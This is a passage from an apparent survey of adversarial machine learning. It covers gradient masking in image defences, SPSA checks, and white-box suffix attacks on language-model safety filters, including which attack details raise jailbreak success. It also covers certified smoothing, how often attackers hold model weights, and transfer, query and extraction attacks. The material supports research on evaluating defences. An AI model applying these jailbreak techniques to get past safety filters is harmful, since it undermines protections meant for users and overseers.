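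A designer can also mask gradients by accident. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained adversarially against a one-step attack learned to mask its gradients, unless the attack began from a random point. The training rewarded the network for defeating that attack, and masking its gradients was one way to do so.

### The defences of 2018 and the warning signs

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers all claimed white-box robustness but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat models the designers had chosen. The table shows four of the seven.

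| Defence | What obstructs the gradient | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations (ImageNet) | Non-differentiable steps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
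| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards typical training images (CIFAR-10) | A long clean-up loop | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding showed the same inversion as the 100-image example. The designers' white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while a transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained model left it with 67%. Both figures came from the designers' own evaluation, so there was evidence of masking before anyone else attacked the defence. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, whereas a model adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had made the model less robust, because the model had trained against an attack too weak to expose its mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same problem in many defences combined with adversarial training.

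The designers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack that accounted for more of the random patterns, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the patterns. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest digit that an image-generating network can produce. In theory, the attack should have reduced accuracy to zero, because some of the network's own digits fool the classifier. But the defence's search for the closest digit is imperfect, and its errors disrupted the attack. A modified attack succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% is only an upper bound on robustness, and part of it may come from these search errors.

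Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the other two methods, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its designers had already checked for all the signs of masking that the study lists:

- A black-box attack does better than the white-box attack.
- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- Random sampling within the allowed set, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
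- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack still fails on some inputs when there is no limit on changes, although the attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else.

Each sign shows that the attack missed something it should have found. The black-box comparison is especially useful because researchers often already have both white-box and black-box results.

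The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case. A black-box attack can expose a weak white-box attack only if it outperforms it. PixelDefend resisted both gradient and transfer attacks in its designers' tests. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the strongest of these, a transfer attack, the model kept 75% accuracy. A tester who compared two weak attacks like these could find no inversion and wrongly conclude that the defence worked.

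### Checking with a search that needs no gradients

Uesato and colleagues proposed a stronger check. They attacked the complete defended model with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates a slope from the model's scores alone. SPSA moves every feature of the input up or down by a small amount δ, choosing each direction at random, then makes the opposite move from the original input and compares the two scores.

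The rounded PDF scanner shows why this works. Take δ = 0.1 and start from the malicious file at (0.60, 0.30). Raising both features by δ gives a score of 0.5 and lowering both gives 0.3, a slope of 1 in the direction (1, 1). Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ gives 0.7, and the opposite move gives 0.1, a slope of 3 in the direction (1, −1). Averaging 1 × (1, 1) and 3 × (1, −1) gives (2, −1), the gradient that the rounding had hidden. An exact gradient describes only the flat step of the rounded score where the file sits, but SPSA moves far enough to reach the neighbouring steps.

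On ImageNet, with changes of at most 2 on the 255-step brightness scale, a classifier protected by JPEG compression had kept 15% accuracy under a transfer attack. SPSA reduced this to zero. Against PixelDefend, with changes of up to 8, SPSA reduced accuracy from 75% to about 10%. Athalye and colleagues had reduced it to 9% by approximating the gradient. The two teams' implementations differed, but two very different methods gave similar results, so it is unlikely that either result was an accident.

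Another of their cases involved no gradient masking. The High-level Guided Denoiser uses a second network to clean up an image before classification. It had won a defence competition against more than 100 black-box attackers who didn't know which defence they faced. Its designers also reported a "white-box" test, but they had built the attack on the undefended classifier and transferred it to the defended one. In Uesato and colleagues' replication, the defence kept 75% accuracy under that test, but accuracy fell to zero when the team ran PGD through both networks together.

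Adversarial training passed the check. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for a model trained partly on unlabelled images, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. The two attacks usually reached similar loss values.

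This is good evidence against masking, though Uesato and colleagues call their result far from conclusive. Both attacks could miss the isolated peaks that Mądry and colleagues allowed for. SPSA also takes a lot of computation. The 2019 test used 8,192 samples in each of 40 rounds, or more than 300,000 per image. If a defence is slow to run, the tester may have to stop early, and the defence will look stronger because attacking it takes longer.

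AutoAttack's black-box component is a check of this kind, but AutoAttack as a whole can still miss many adversarial examples. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from existing parts. It tries different search algorithms and loss functions, removes layers, and replaces non-differentiable steps with approximations. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% additional adversarial examples compared with AutoAttack. On the other 14 it did about as well, usually in half the time.

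Yao and colleagues added BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. Some of the 24 models had random or non-differentiable parts, which RobustBench's rules exclude, so the largest gaps may not apply to models on that leaderboard. The result also qualifies Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues automated the trial and error, but they accept that inventing a new kind of attack still requires a person.

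### Language models and the cost of small mistakes

The same gap appears with language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how much each part of a white-box attack mattered. They tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The attacker could add 20 tokens to the end of each of 50 harmful requests. They measured robustness as the share of responses that contained a stock refusal phrase.

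Four of the defences were deterministic, meaning they treat the same prompt the same way every time. One filters out text that a language model finds improbable, and the other three add safety instructions or examples to the prompt. Robustness fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of defence and model, and to 2% in the other. Attackers who didn't adapt to the defence did far worse. Llama-3-8B with the filter refused every request when Chen and colleagues built the attack text on the undefended version, but none when they attacked the filtered model directly.

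They got those results only after careful engineering. To see which parts of the attack mattered, they changed one at a time, using Llama-3-8B with the filter. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference version, 100 steps | 88.0% |
| Optimised against the model without its filter | 8.0% |
| Text divided into tokens differently in the search and the final test | 9.3% |
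| Search restarted from the same text for every request | 36.0% |
| Gradients used to choose candidate tokens | 42.7% |
| Stronger version, up to 500 steps | 99.3% |

The attacker had the weights in every row, yet a tester could have reported that the filtered model was 92% robust or less than 1% robust, depending on the version. The tokenisation error is the most worrying because it looks like a minor software detail. An extra space can change how a model divides text into tokens, so the tester may spend the whole search improving a sequence that the model never receives.

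The gradient result complicates the argument that white-box access helps because gradients reduce the compute the search needs. The reference version tries token replacements without using the gradient, measures the loss for each and keeps the best. Using gradients to choose the candidates cut the success rate from 88.0% to 42.7%. Chen and colleagues explain that many defences have non-differentiable parts, and that earlier work had found gradients of little help in this kind of attack. But the three runs with gradients succeeded 42%, 82% and 4% of the time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

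Access to the weights still gave the attacker an advantage here. The reference version tested 51,200 candidates for each request, and the attacker could measure the loss for each one privately and exactly. An outsider would need a service that reveals token probabilities and allows that many queries.

The results were very different for three randomised defences, which mask or replace some of the tokens or characters before the text is processed. Under the white-box attack, models with these defences still refused 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues call these figures loose upper bounds and think the randomness disrupted the attack's search. They expect true robustness to be quite low, arguing that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look safe to a detector, for example by adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger.

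The history of randomised image defences makes this plausible, but the example doesn't settle it. If the added words do tell the model to refuse, the attacker gets past the detector but receives a refusal. A successful attack has to fool the detector and still get a harmful answer, which is harder than fooling the detector alone. The white-box test therefore leaves the robustness of these defences largely unknown.

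In one of their tests, a black-box attack did much more damage than the white-box attack, but the black-box attacker could write a much longer prompt, so the two attacks had different sets of allowed changes. The black-box attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, left Vicuna-7B with 16% robustness when the model was defended by random token replacement. The white-box attack left it with 82%.

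How refusals are counted also matters. This defence uses another model to repair the text after the random replacements, and in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a request to hack into a network became a request to log in to one after the repair. The model's harmless answer would count as a successful attack because it contained no refusal. Without any defence, Vicuna-7B had 66% robustness against the same black-box attack, so some of the apparent damage may come from the defence changing what the user asked.

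### What certificates add

A better attack can only lower the upper bound, so the defender needs a certificate to raise the lower one. Chen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the results. A small change to the input has a limited effect on which noisy copies are likely, and this limits how far the average can move.

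Smoothing was first developed for images, usually with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. If the model gives the correct label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, the correct label keeps a majority after any change shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

in ℓ2 distance, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16. The proof uses nothing about the model except $p_A$, so masked gradients cannot distort it.

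For text, the noise can consist of masking each token independently with probability β. Suppose that a safety detector flags a share $p_A$ of the masked copies of a harmful request, and an attacker then replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masking hides all $d$ replacements, and the detector receives the same text as it would have without the attack. In all other cases we assume the worst, that the attacker fools the detector completely. The share of copies flagged after the attack is therefore at least

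$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

If β = 0.1 and $p_A$ = 0.999, the detector must still flag at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, or 0.9%, of the copies after two replacements. After three, the guaranteed share is zero. The number of replacements the certificate covers depends on what share of copies must be flagged before the system rejects a request. Chen and colleagues set this threshold at 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000, so in this example the certificate covers two replacements. If the threshold were 10%, it would cover none, because even one replacement could reduce the flagged share to 9.9%.

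Their measured certificates are similarly small. For a GPT-4o safety detector with random token replacement, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. The researchers estimated by hand that, on average, about 2.12 tokens could change before a request stopped being harmful. The certificate is therefore close to the limit for these short requests, but that limit is low.

In a second setting, they added padding to the end of each request and left its first ten tokens untouched. With more noise, the certificate for a Llama-3-8B detector covered an average of 6.41 replacements in the rest of the text. The certificates cover replacements but not insertions or deletions, so they don't guarantee that the detector is safe against added text, even if it is six tokens or shorter. They also apply only to the detector, so they don't show whether the language model behind it would give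 a harmful answer.

The very low threshold is a practical weakness. If one flagged copy in 22,000 is enough to reject a request, the underlying detector must almost never flag harmless text by mistake. Chen and colleagues wrote a cautious prompt for the detector and chose the threshold using harmless requests, but they have no independent estimate of how often the defence would reject harmless requests in use. In a separate analysis of six detector configurations, raising the threshold to 10% or more reduced the average certificate to zero replacements.

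The proof also relies on an estimate of $p_A$. For each request, Chen and colleagues tested a million noisy copies and used a lower limit that holds with 99% confidence. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. But the average of 6.41 replacements is far below the 20 tokens available to their white-box attacker, so the certificates leave it largely uncertain how robust the randomised defences are to that attack.

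## How often real attackers have the model's weights

Most companies keep their models on their own servers and send customers only the answers. An outsider who wants the weights has to break in, bribe an employee or wait for a leak, and someone who can do that can usually do more harm in simpler ways. Critics of white-box testing therefore argue that it prepares defenders for an attacker they will probably never meet. Real attackers use simple tricks, and making a model robust costs money and lowers its accuracy.

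### The economic objection

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this objection into a formula. They compare a normal model, which every attack fools, with a robust one, which gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. Let $A$ be the normal model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The two models do equally well when

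$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = (1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big].$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is $pA$. With a normal model that is 95% accurate and attacks that make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The formula also leaves out the computing needed for training, which Raff and his co-authors put at 100 to over 1,000 times the normal amount for a robust model. That seems high for adversarial training, where a ten-step attack requires about eleven gradient computations for every one in normal training.

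We can apply the same reasoning to the earlier RobustBench figures. The strongest CIFAR-10 model is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the undefended one, and it withstands at most 73.71% of attacks. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the defended model is the better choice once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, that threshold falls to about one input in 6,700. Raff and his co-authors accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad.

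Raff and colleagues set $p$ close to zero for white-box attacks on deployed models, which makes almost any spending on robustness look wasteful. They chose this value by judgement rather than measuring it. They argue that an attacker with so much access has easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the written record instead, and a malware author can hide a file's contents with an off-the-shelf "packing" tool.

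Microsoft's red team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's products by attacking them, came to a similar view from experience. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. One model that accepts images and text usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. Gradient methods also typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The team published no success rates comparing the two kinds of attack, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

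In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk to fellow researchers, Carlini urged them to attack real systems under realistic threat models. He said that attacking a content filter would involve new constraints, including a limited number of queries, an unknown architecture and unknown image processing.

### What attackers have been caught doing

The best-known evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by a group that included researchers at Meta and Norton. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They also presented three cases from industry.

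The first was a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team looked closely at 100 evasive pages and found that the attackers had used decades-old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. The team saw no sign that anyone had used gradients.

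But this sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the team was very unlikely to find a good white-box attack in it. If an attacker had pushed a page well past the decision boundary, as Biggio and colleagues describe, the detector would have labelled it harmless with high confidence, and no expert would have checked it.

The second case was Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The system's response combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not know how they were detected, or even that a model was involved. An attacker with the deep-learning model's weights would still have to get past the system's other defences.

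The third was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out people's time. The contest doesn't show how often attackers have the weights, since the teams faced a black-box detector.

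The group also found that, of 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The meaning of "white-box" also varied between papers. A white-box attacker had the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew almost everything about the model except the training data. Counting the papers that use the term "white-box" therefore isn't enough to show how often researchers assume full access.

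Apruzzese and his co-authors write "we cannot prove it (yet)" about their title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, and they call for forensic research that could identify adversarial examples after the fact.

Later work has added data but hasn't settled the question. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, then reviewed by hand 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible changes explained 35% to 76% of the misses. Many pages had no logo, an outdated one or one with extra text.

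On the remaining pages, the logo looked much like the real one. Some of these logos scored just under a detector's similarity threshold, and one fake Facebook logo had changes in areas that may affect a model but that people would hardly notice. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be manipulating logos deliberately to stay below such thresholds. The evidence for this is weak, because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and for one detector most of these scores were spread between 0.60 and the threshold of 0.83. The team had also retrained the detectors for the study, so the attackers can't have designed their pages against those exact models. We also can't treat an outdated logo as a deliberate trick, because the attacker may simply have copied an old page.

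*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the general claim to systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Attackers there lack the model's gradients, the systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and dependencies between traffic features limit what an attacker can change. The paper also states that nobody has concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this, so the statement shouldn't count as a second observation.

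### What outsiders can reach

Studies of attacks can only cover the attacks that someone noticed. Another approach is to ask the people who build models what an outsider could get. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) did this with an anonymous survey of 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. The respondents worked directly with AI models or their data, and about half had models in production. Those with several projects answered for only one.

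Three-quarters of respondents (75.5%) said that outsiders had no access to the model, and 7.7% said it was publicly available. To fool a deployed model, an attacker must also be able to submit an input to it. Only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, reported that outsiders could do both, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had access to the model.

These results support the critics on white-box attacks, but the survey also raises doubts about the usual black-box research. The next table covers the 11 attack papers that Grosse and her co-authors took from an earlier review. It compares the number of queries practitioners allow with the fewest that the published black-box attacks needed.

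| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| No limit | 16% | |

The other 19% of practitioners didn't answer. Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few practitioners set a limit in that range. An attacker with no query limit could use any of these methods, while one restricted to fewer than 100 queries could use only two. Researchers therefore also assume a moderate number of queries for convenience, and replacing white-box tests with standard query attacks wouldn't automatically make the tests realistic.

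The 4.1% is a rough figure. Even in a random sample of this size, it would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They warn that people could report only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher.

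The survey also gives every project equal weight. A model inside an antivirus product on millions of computers counts as much as a prototype that nobody uses. The 4.1% is therefore an estimate of the share of projects open to white-box attack, and the share of people who depend on models open to such attack could be much larger or smaller.

The researchers found no significant correlation between whether outsiders could access the model and any factor they tested, including respondents' knowledge of security and company size. They suggest that business models or the type of application may explain the differences. If so, a company that keeps its weights private today may be doing so for commercial reasons, and could publish them later for similar reasons.

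### When attackers do have the weights

Anyone can download a published model, such as the Llama models that Chen and colleagues attacked, and compute its gradients. An attacker who only wants to use their own copy has little need for adversarial inputs, because they can remove any filter or retrain the model. White-box attacks matter when somebody else deploys the model, such as a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on it. The attacker can then develop a prompt on their own copy and use it on the company's system.

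A private model's abilities don't stay exclusive for long. Raff and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which Microsoft licensed exclusively in 2020. By 2022, open-source developers had released a free model with much of the same capability. Attackers still don't have GPT-3's weights, but they have a better surrogate for it, and companies have a reason to build products on a model whose weights are available to everyone.

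A program that classifies files or photos offline must store its model on the user's device. The maker can encrypt the weights, but the device must decrypt them to run the model, so a determined user can usually extract them unless special hardware protects them.

The antivirus company Cylance sold a product that contained a machine-learning detector and a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. Raff and colleagues recount that outsiders reverse-engineered the list from the product and added text from it to malicious files, which the detector then judged harmless. The outsiders reported the weakness to Cylance. Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they say robust machine learning was one of the only workable remedies in this case, because an antivirus company has to distribute its product to customers.

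The attackers who bypassed Cylance had the whole product and found a shortcut by looking through it, which didn't require gradients. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still have access to the model. A tester with full access who only runs PGD may miss weaknesses that someone reading the code carefully would find.

**Models built on a public base.** Almost half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents (48.1%) trained a third-party model further on their own data (fine-tuning). Only about a quarter said they used no third-party models. If the base model is public, the attacker has the original weights but not the changes from fine-tuning, which makes this a grey-box case. Networks pretrained on ImageNet are such a common starting point in computer vision that an attacker can often guess which one a company used.

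Partial knowledge can be much less useful than the real weights. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers who didn't know the target's training data succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access. An attacker who has the exact base model might do better than 33%. The 7.7% of models that practitioners described as public excludes private models closely related to public ones.

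In 2020 journalists reported that a facial-recognition company had misconfigured a web service, leaving its code and training data open to anyone. Raff and colleagues say this created the potential for white-box attacks. If the files didn't include the weights, it was strictly a grey-box case, but an attacker could have used the code and data to train a close copy of the model. Raff and colleagues rightly treat robustness here as a second line of defence, needed only because basic security had failed. But a second line of defence is useful only if it works once the first has failed, and a white-box test simulates that situation.

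None of the eight attacks that Raff and colleagues examined involved stealing a file of weights. In two of them, the attackers built an imitation of the model from information that the target gave out, which is a black-box method. But we should expect to hear least about theft, because a thief has no reason to announce it and the owner may not notice, since copying a file leaves the original in place. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), citing earlier research, notes that attacks on machine-learning systems are considerably more frequent than many practitioners realise.

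### Does rarity justify a weaker test?

The evidence that white-box attacks are rare today is fairly good for models behind an interface, but poor for models that run on customers' devices. Even if these attacks are rare, we need a further argument to conclude that we can judge a defence without them, and there are several replies to that argument.

The weights may become available after the defence is in use, which is the concern behind Kerckhoffs's principle, and a defender can't recall a file that strangers have copied. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model regularly, perhaps every quarter, so that attacks on the old version fail on the new one. Carlini and Wagner's transfer experiment gives reason to doubt that they would.

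Another reply is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Phishers stretch logos because this gets past detectors. If defenders fix that, phishers will try something else, so their current methods show where defences are weakest today but reveal much less about what attackers could do if they had to. Raff and colleagues likewise expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in, and they advise companies to plan for robustness in the long term.

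Attackers may never get that far down the list. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of a criminal operation is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. If he is right, criminals might not find gradient attacks attractive even with free access to the weights, and might go on using bribery, stolen passwords and packed files.

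But some simple attacks differ from white-box attacks only in efficiency. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who doesn't compute gradients. The search is almost the same as in the gradient attack, except that this attacker picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. Gradient masking would do little to stop this attacker, so a white-box test thorough enough to expose masking is useful even if the eventual attacker never gets the weights.

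The economic objection also concerns a different decision, because Raff and colleagues' formula is for working out whether a robust model is worth its price, not whether to test a defence. Testing is much cheaper, even if it takes a skilled person several days. A company can learn that its defence fails under full access and still reasonably decide to use it, because the weights are on a guarded server and a successful attack would cost the company little. But it can't reasonably skip the test and assume that the defence would hold if the weights leaked.

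Apruzzese and colleagues make the best case for relaxing the standard. They argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. The designer of such a defence has to say what the attacker must not know, test the defence against the best attack available without that knowledge, and know how likely it is to stay secret. Raff and colleagues advise banks, governments and companies whose models go into other firms' products to take robustness seriously now, because their attackers have the money or the motive to try to uncover whatever is hidden.

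## How attackers without the weights work, and what it costs them

An attacker who can't get a model's weights can build the attack on a similar model, search for weak points by studying the target's answers, or use those answers to train a copy. All three methods can work well, but each places burdens on the attacker that a white-box tester doesn't face and a white-box score doesn't measure.

### Why attacks transfer between models

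Two networks trained for the same task usually end up with similar decision boundaries. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured this by moving away from a data point in one direction and recording where each of two models' predictions changed. The gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the point to either of them. An attacker who pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary will therefore probably push it across the target's as well.

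The PDF scanner from the first section shows what the surrogate has to get right. Its score has weights $w$ = (2, −1), and the attacker may move each feature by ε = 0.20. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a linear surrogate with weights $v$. The scanner's score then falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i).$$

A surrogate with weights (1, −3) copies the scanner poorly, but its weights have the right signs. An attack built on it reaches the same corner as the white-box attack, the score falls by 0.60, and the file passes as harmless. A surrogate with weights (2, 0.5) wrongly counts ordinary text as evidence of malice, so the attacker lowers both features. The score falls by only 0.20, and the scanner still flags the file.

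*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three factors that affect transfer. Two of them, the size of the target's gradient and how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with it, appear in this formula. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may reach a local maximum of the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have.

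Of the three factors, only the size of the gradient depends on the target alone. A defence that makes a model less sensitive across the whole allowed range should therefore help against both white-box and transfer attacks. This is a good reason to expect the two kinds of result to be related. The other two factors depend on which surrogate the attacker has, so a white-box test can't measure them.

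Alignment can also get worse during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that after some initial steps, the surrogate's gradient and the target's may differ more and more, so each step moves the image to a point where the surrogate's gradient is less useful for attacking the target.

### When transfer fails

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks from 18 surrogate models against 163 other models. The attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks from undefended surrogates removed 49.20 percentage points more accuracy, on average, than attacks from the best defended surrogate. Most earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

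*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reaches a somewhat different conclusion, that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer more broadly. These surrogates tend to rely on larger and more meaningful parts of an image, while attacks on ordinary models exploit details specific to one network. The exception in the paper is closely related models, such as two sizes of the same architecture, where attacks made on ordinary surrogates also transfer well. If many of Fenaux and colleagues' undefended models were closely related, both findings could be right.

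The best surrogate also depends on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), one attack transferred best between detectors built on the same underlying network, while another transferred best between detectors with the same pretraining and training data. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the tester chose an unsuitable surrogate. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a transfer rate of 0.6% between two ballot classifiers, which on its own is weak evidence that either classifier is robust.

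Whether an attack transfers also depends on what the attacker alters. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on raw images with attacks on the values inside a network's layers. The image attacks worked about as well, or slightly worse, on other classifiers as on the original. Attacks on the internal values mostly failed to transfer, with some exceptions at the first layer. The models seem to share weaknesses in how they respond to pixels but encode those pixels differently in their layers. So a white-box test that alters internal values may find weaknesses that an outsider can't exploit using a surrogate.

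### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. If the target returns a score $g$, the attacker can estimate its slope for feature $i$ by finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. Take $h$ = 0.05 and the malicious file at (0.60, 0.30).

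| Input sent to the scanner | Score |
|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.30) | 0.50 |
| (0.55, 0.30) | 0.30 |
| (0.60, 0.35) | 0.35 |
| (0.60, 0.25) | 0.45 |

The slopes are (0.50 − 0.30)/0.10 = 2 and (0.35 − 0.45)/0.10 = −1, the same gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. The PGD attack in the first section succeeded on its second step, so this attacker needs eight queries to estimate the gradients. On an ImageNet picture, each step would take about 300,000 queries.

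Practical attacks use far fewer queries. Some estimate the gradient from a few random directions, and others try random changes and keep those that improve the score. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report that such methods can often cause an untargeted error in fewer than 100 queries. Random search tends to work better when the size of the change is fixed, and gradient estimation when the attacker wants the smallest possible change.

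### Searching from final answers

If the scanner returns only "malicious" or "harmless", the attacker has to look for the decision boundary instead. They can start from a file that already passes, such as one at (0.20, 0.70), and search the line between the two files. Let $t$ be the distance along this line, with the malicious file at 0 and the harmless one at 1. The attacker tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats:

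| Query | Position $t$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | harmless |
| 2 | 0.25 | malicious |
| 3 | 0.375 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.3125 | malicious |

The point at $t$ = 0.375 is (0.45, 0.45). It passes as harmless and is within 0.20 of the original on both features, so the attack has succeeded after four queries.

With images, the first direction rarely gives a small enough change, so the attacker has to find a better direction. Some attacks measure the distance to the boundary along many slightly different directions. Others send one query per direction to check whether it reaches the boundary sooner than the current one, then average the results. The first attack of this type, Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later methods have reduced this by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000.

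Hiding the scores still makes the attacker's job much harder. Suya and colleagues note that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack using only labels succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks using all the scores succeed almost every time. The white-box result is the same in both cases because hiding the scores doesn't change the model.

### Rebuilding the target from its answers

The third route, called model extraction, is to train a surrogate on the target's answers and build white-box attacks on it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to show that this could work against a remotely hosted neural network whose training data and architecture the attacker didn't know.

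Copying a model by asking about every input is impossible. A handwritten digit of 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, gives $256^{784}$ inputs. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise, but the surrogate failed to learn from it. They therefore began with a small set of realistic images, obtained the target's labels and trained a surrogate $F$. They then added a new image for each existing image $x$:

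$$x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big).$$

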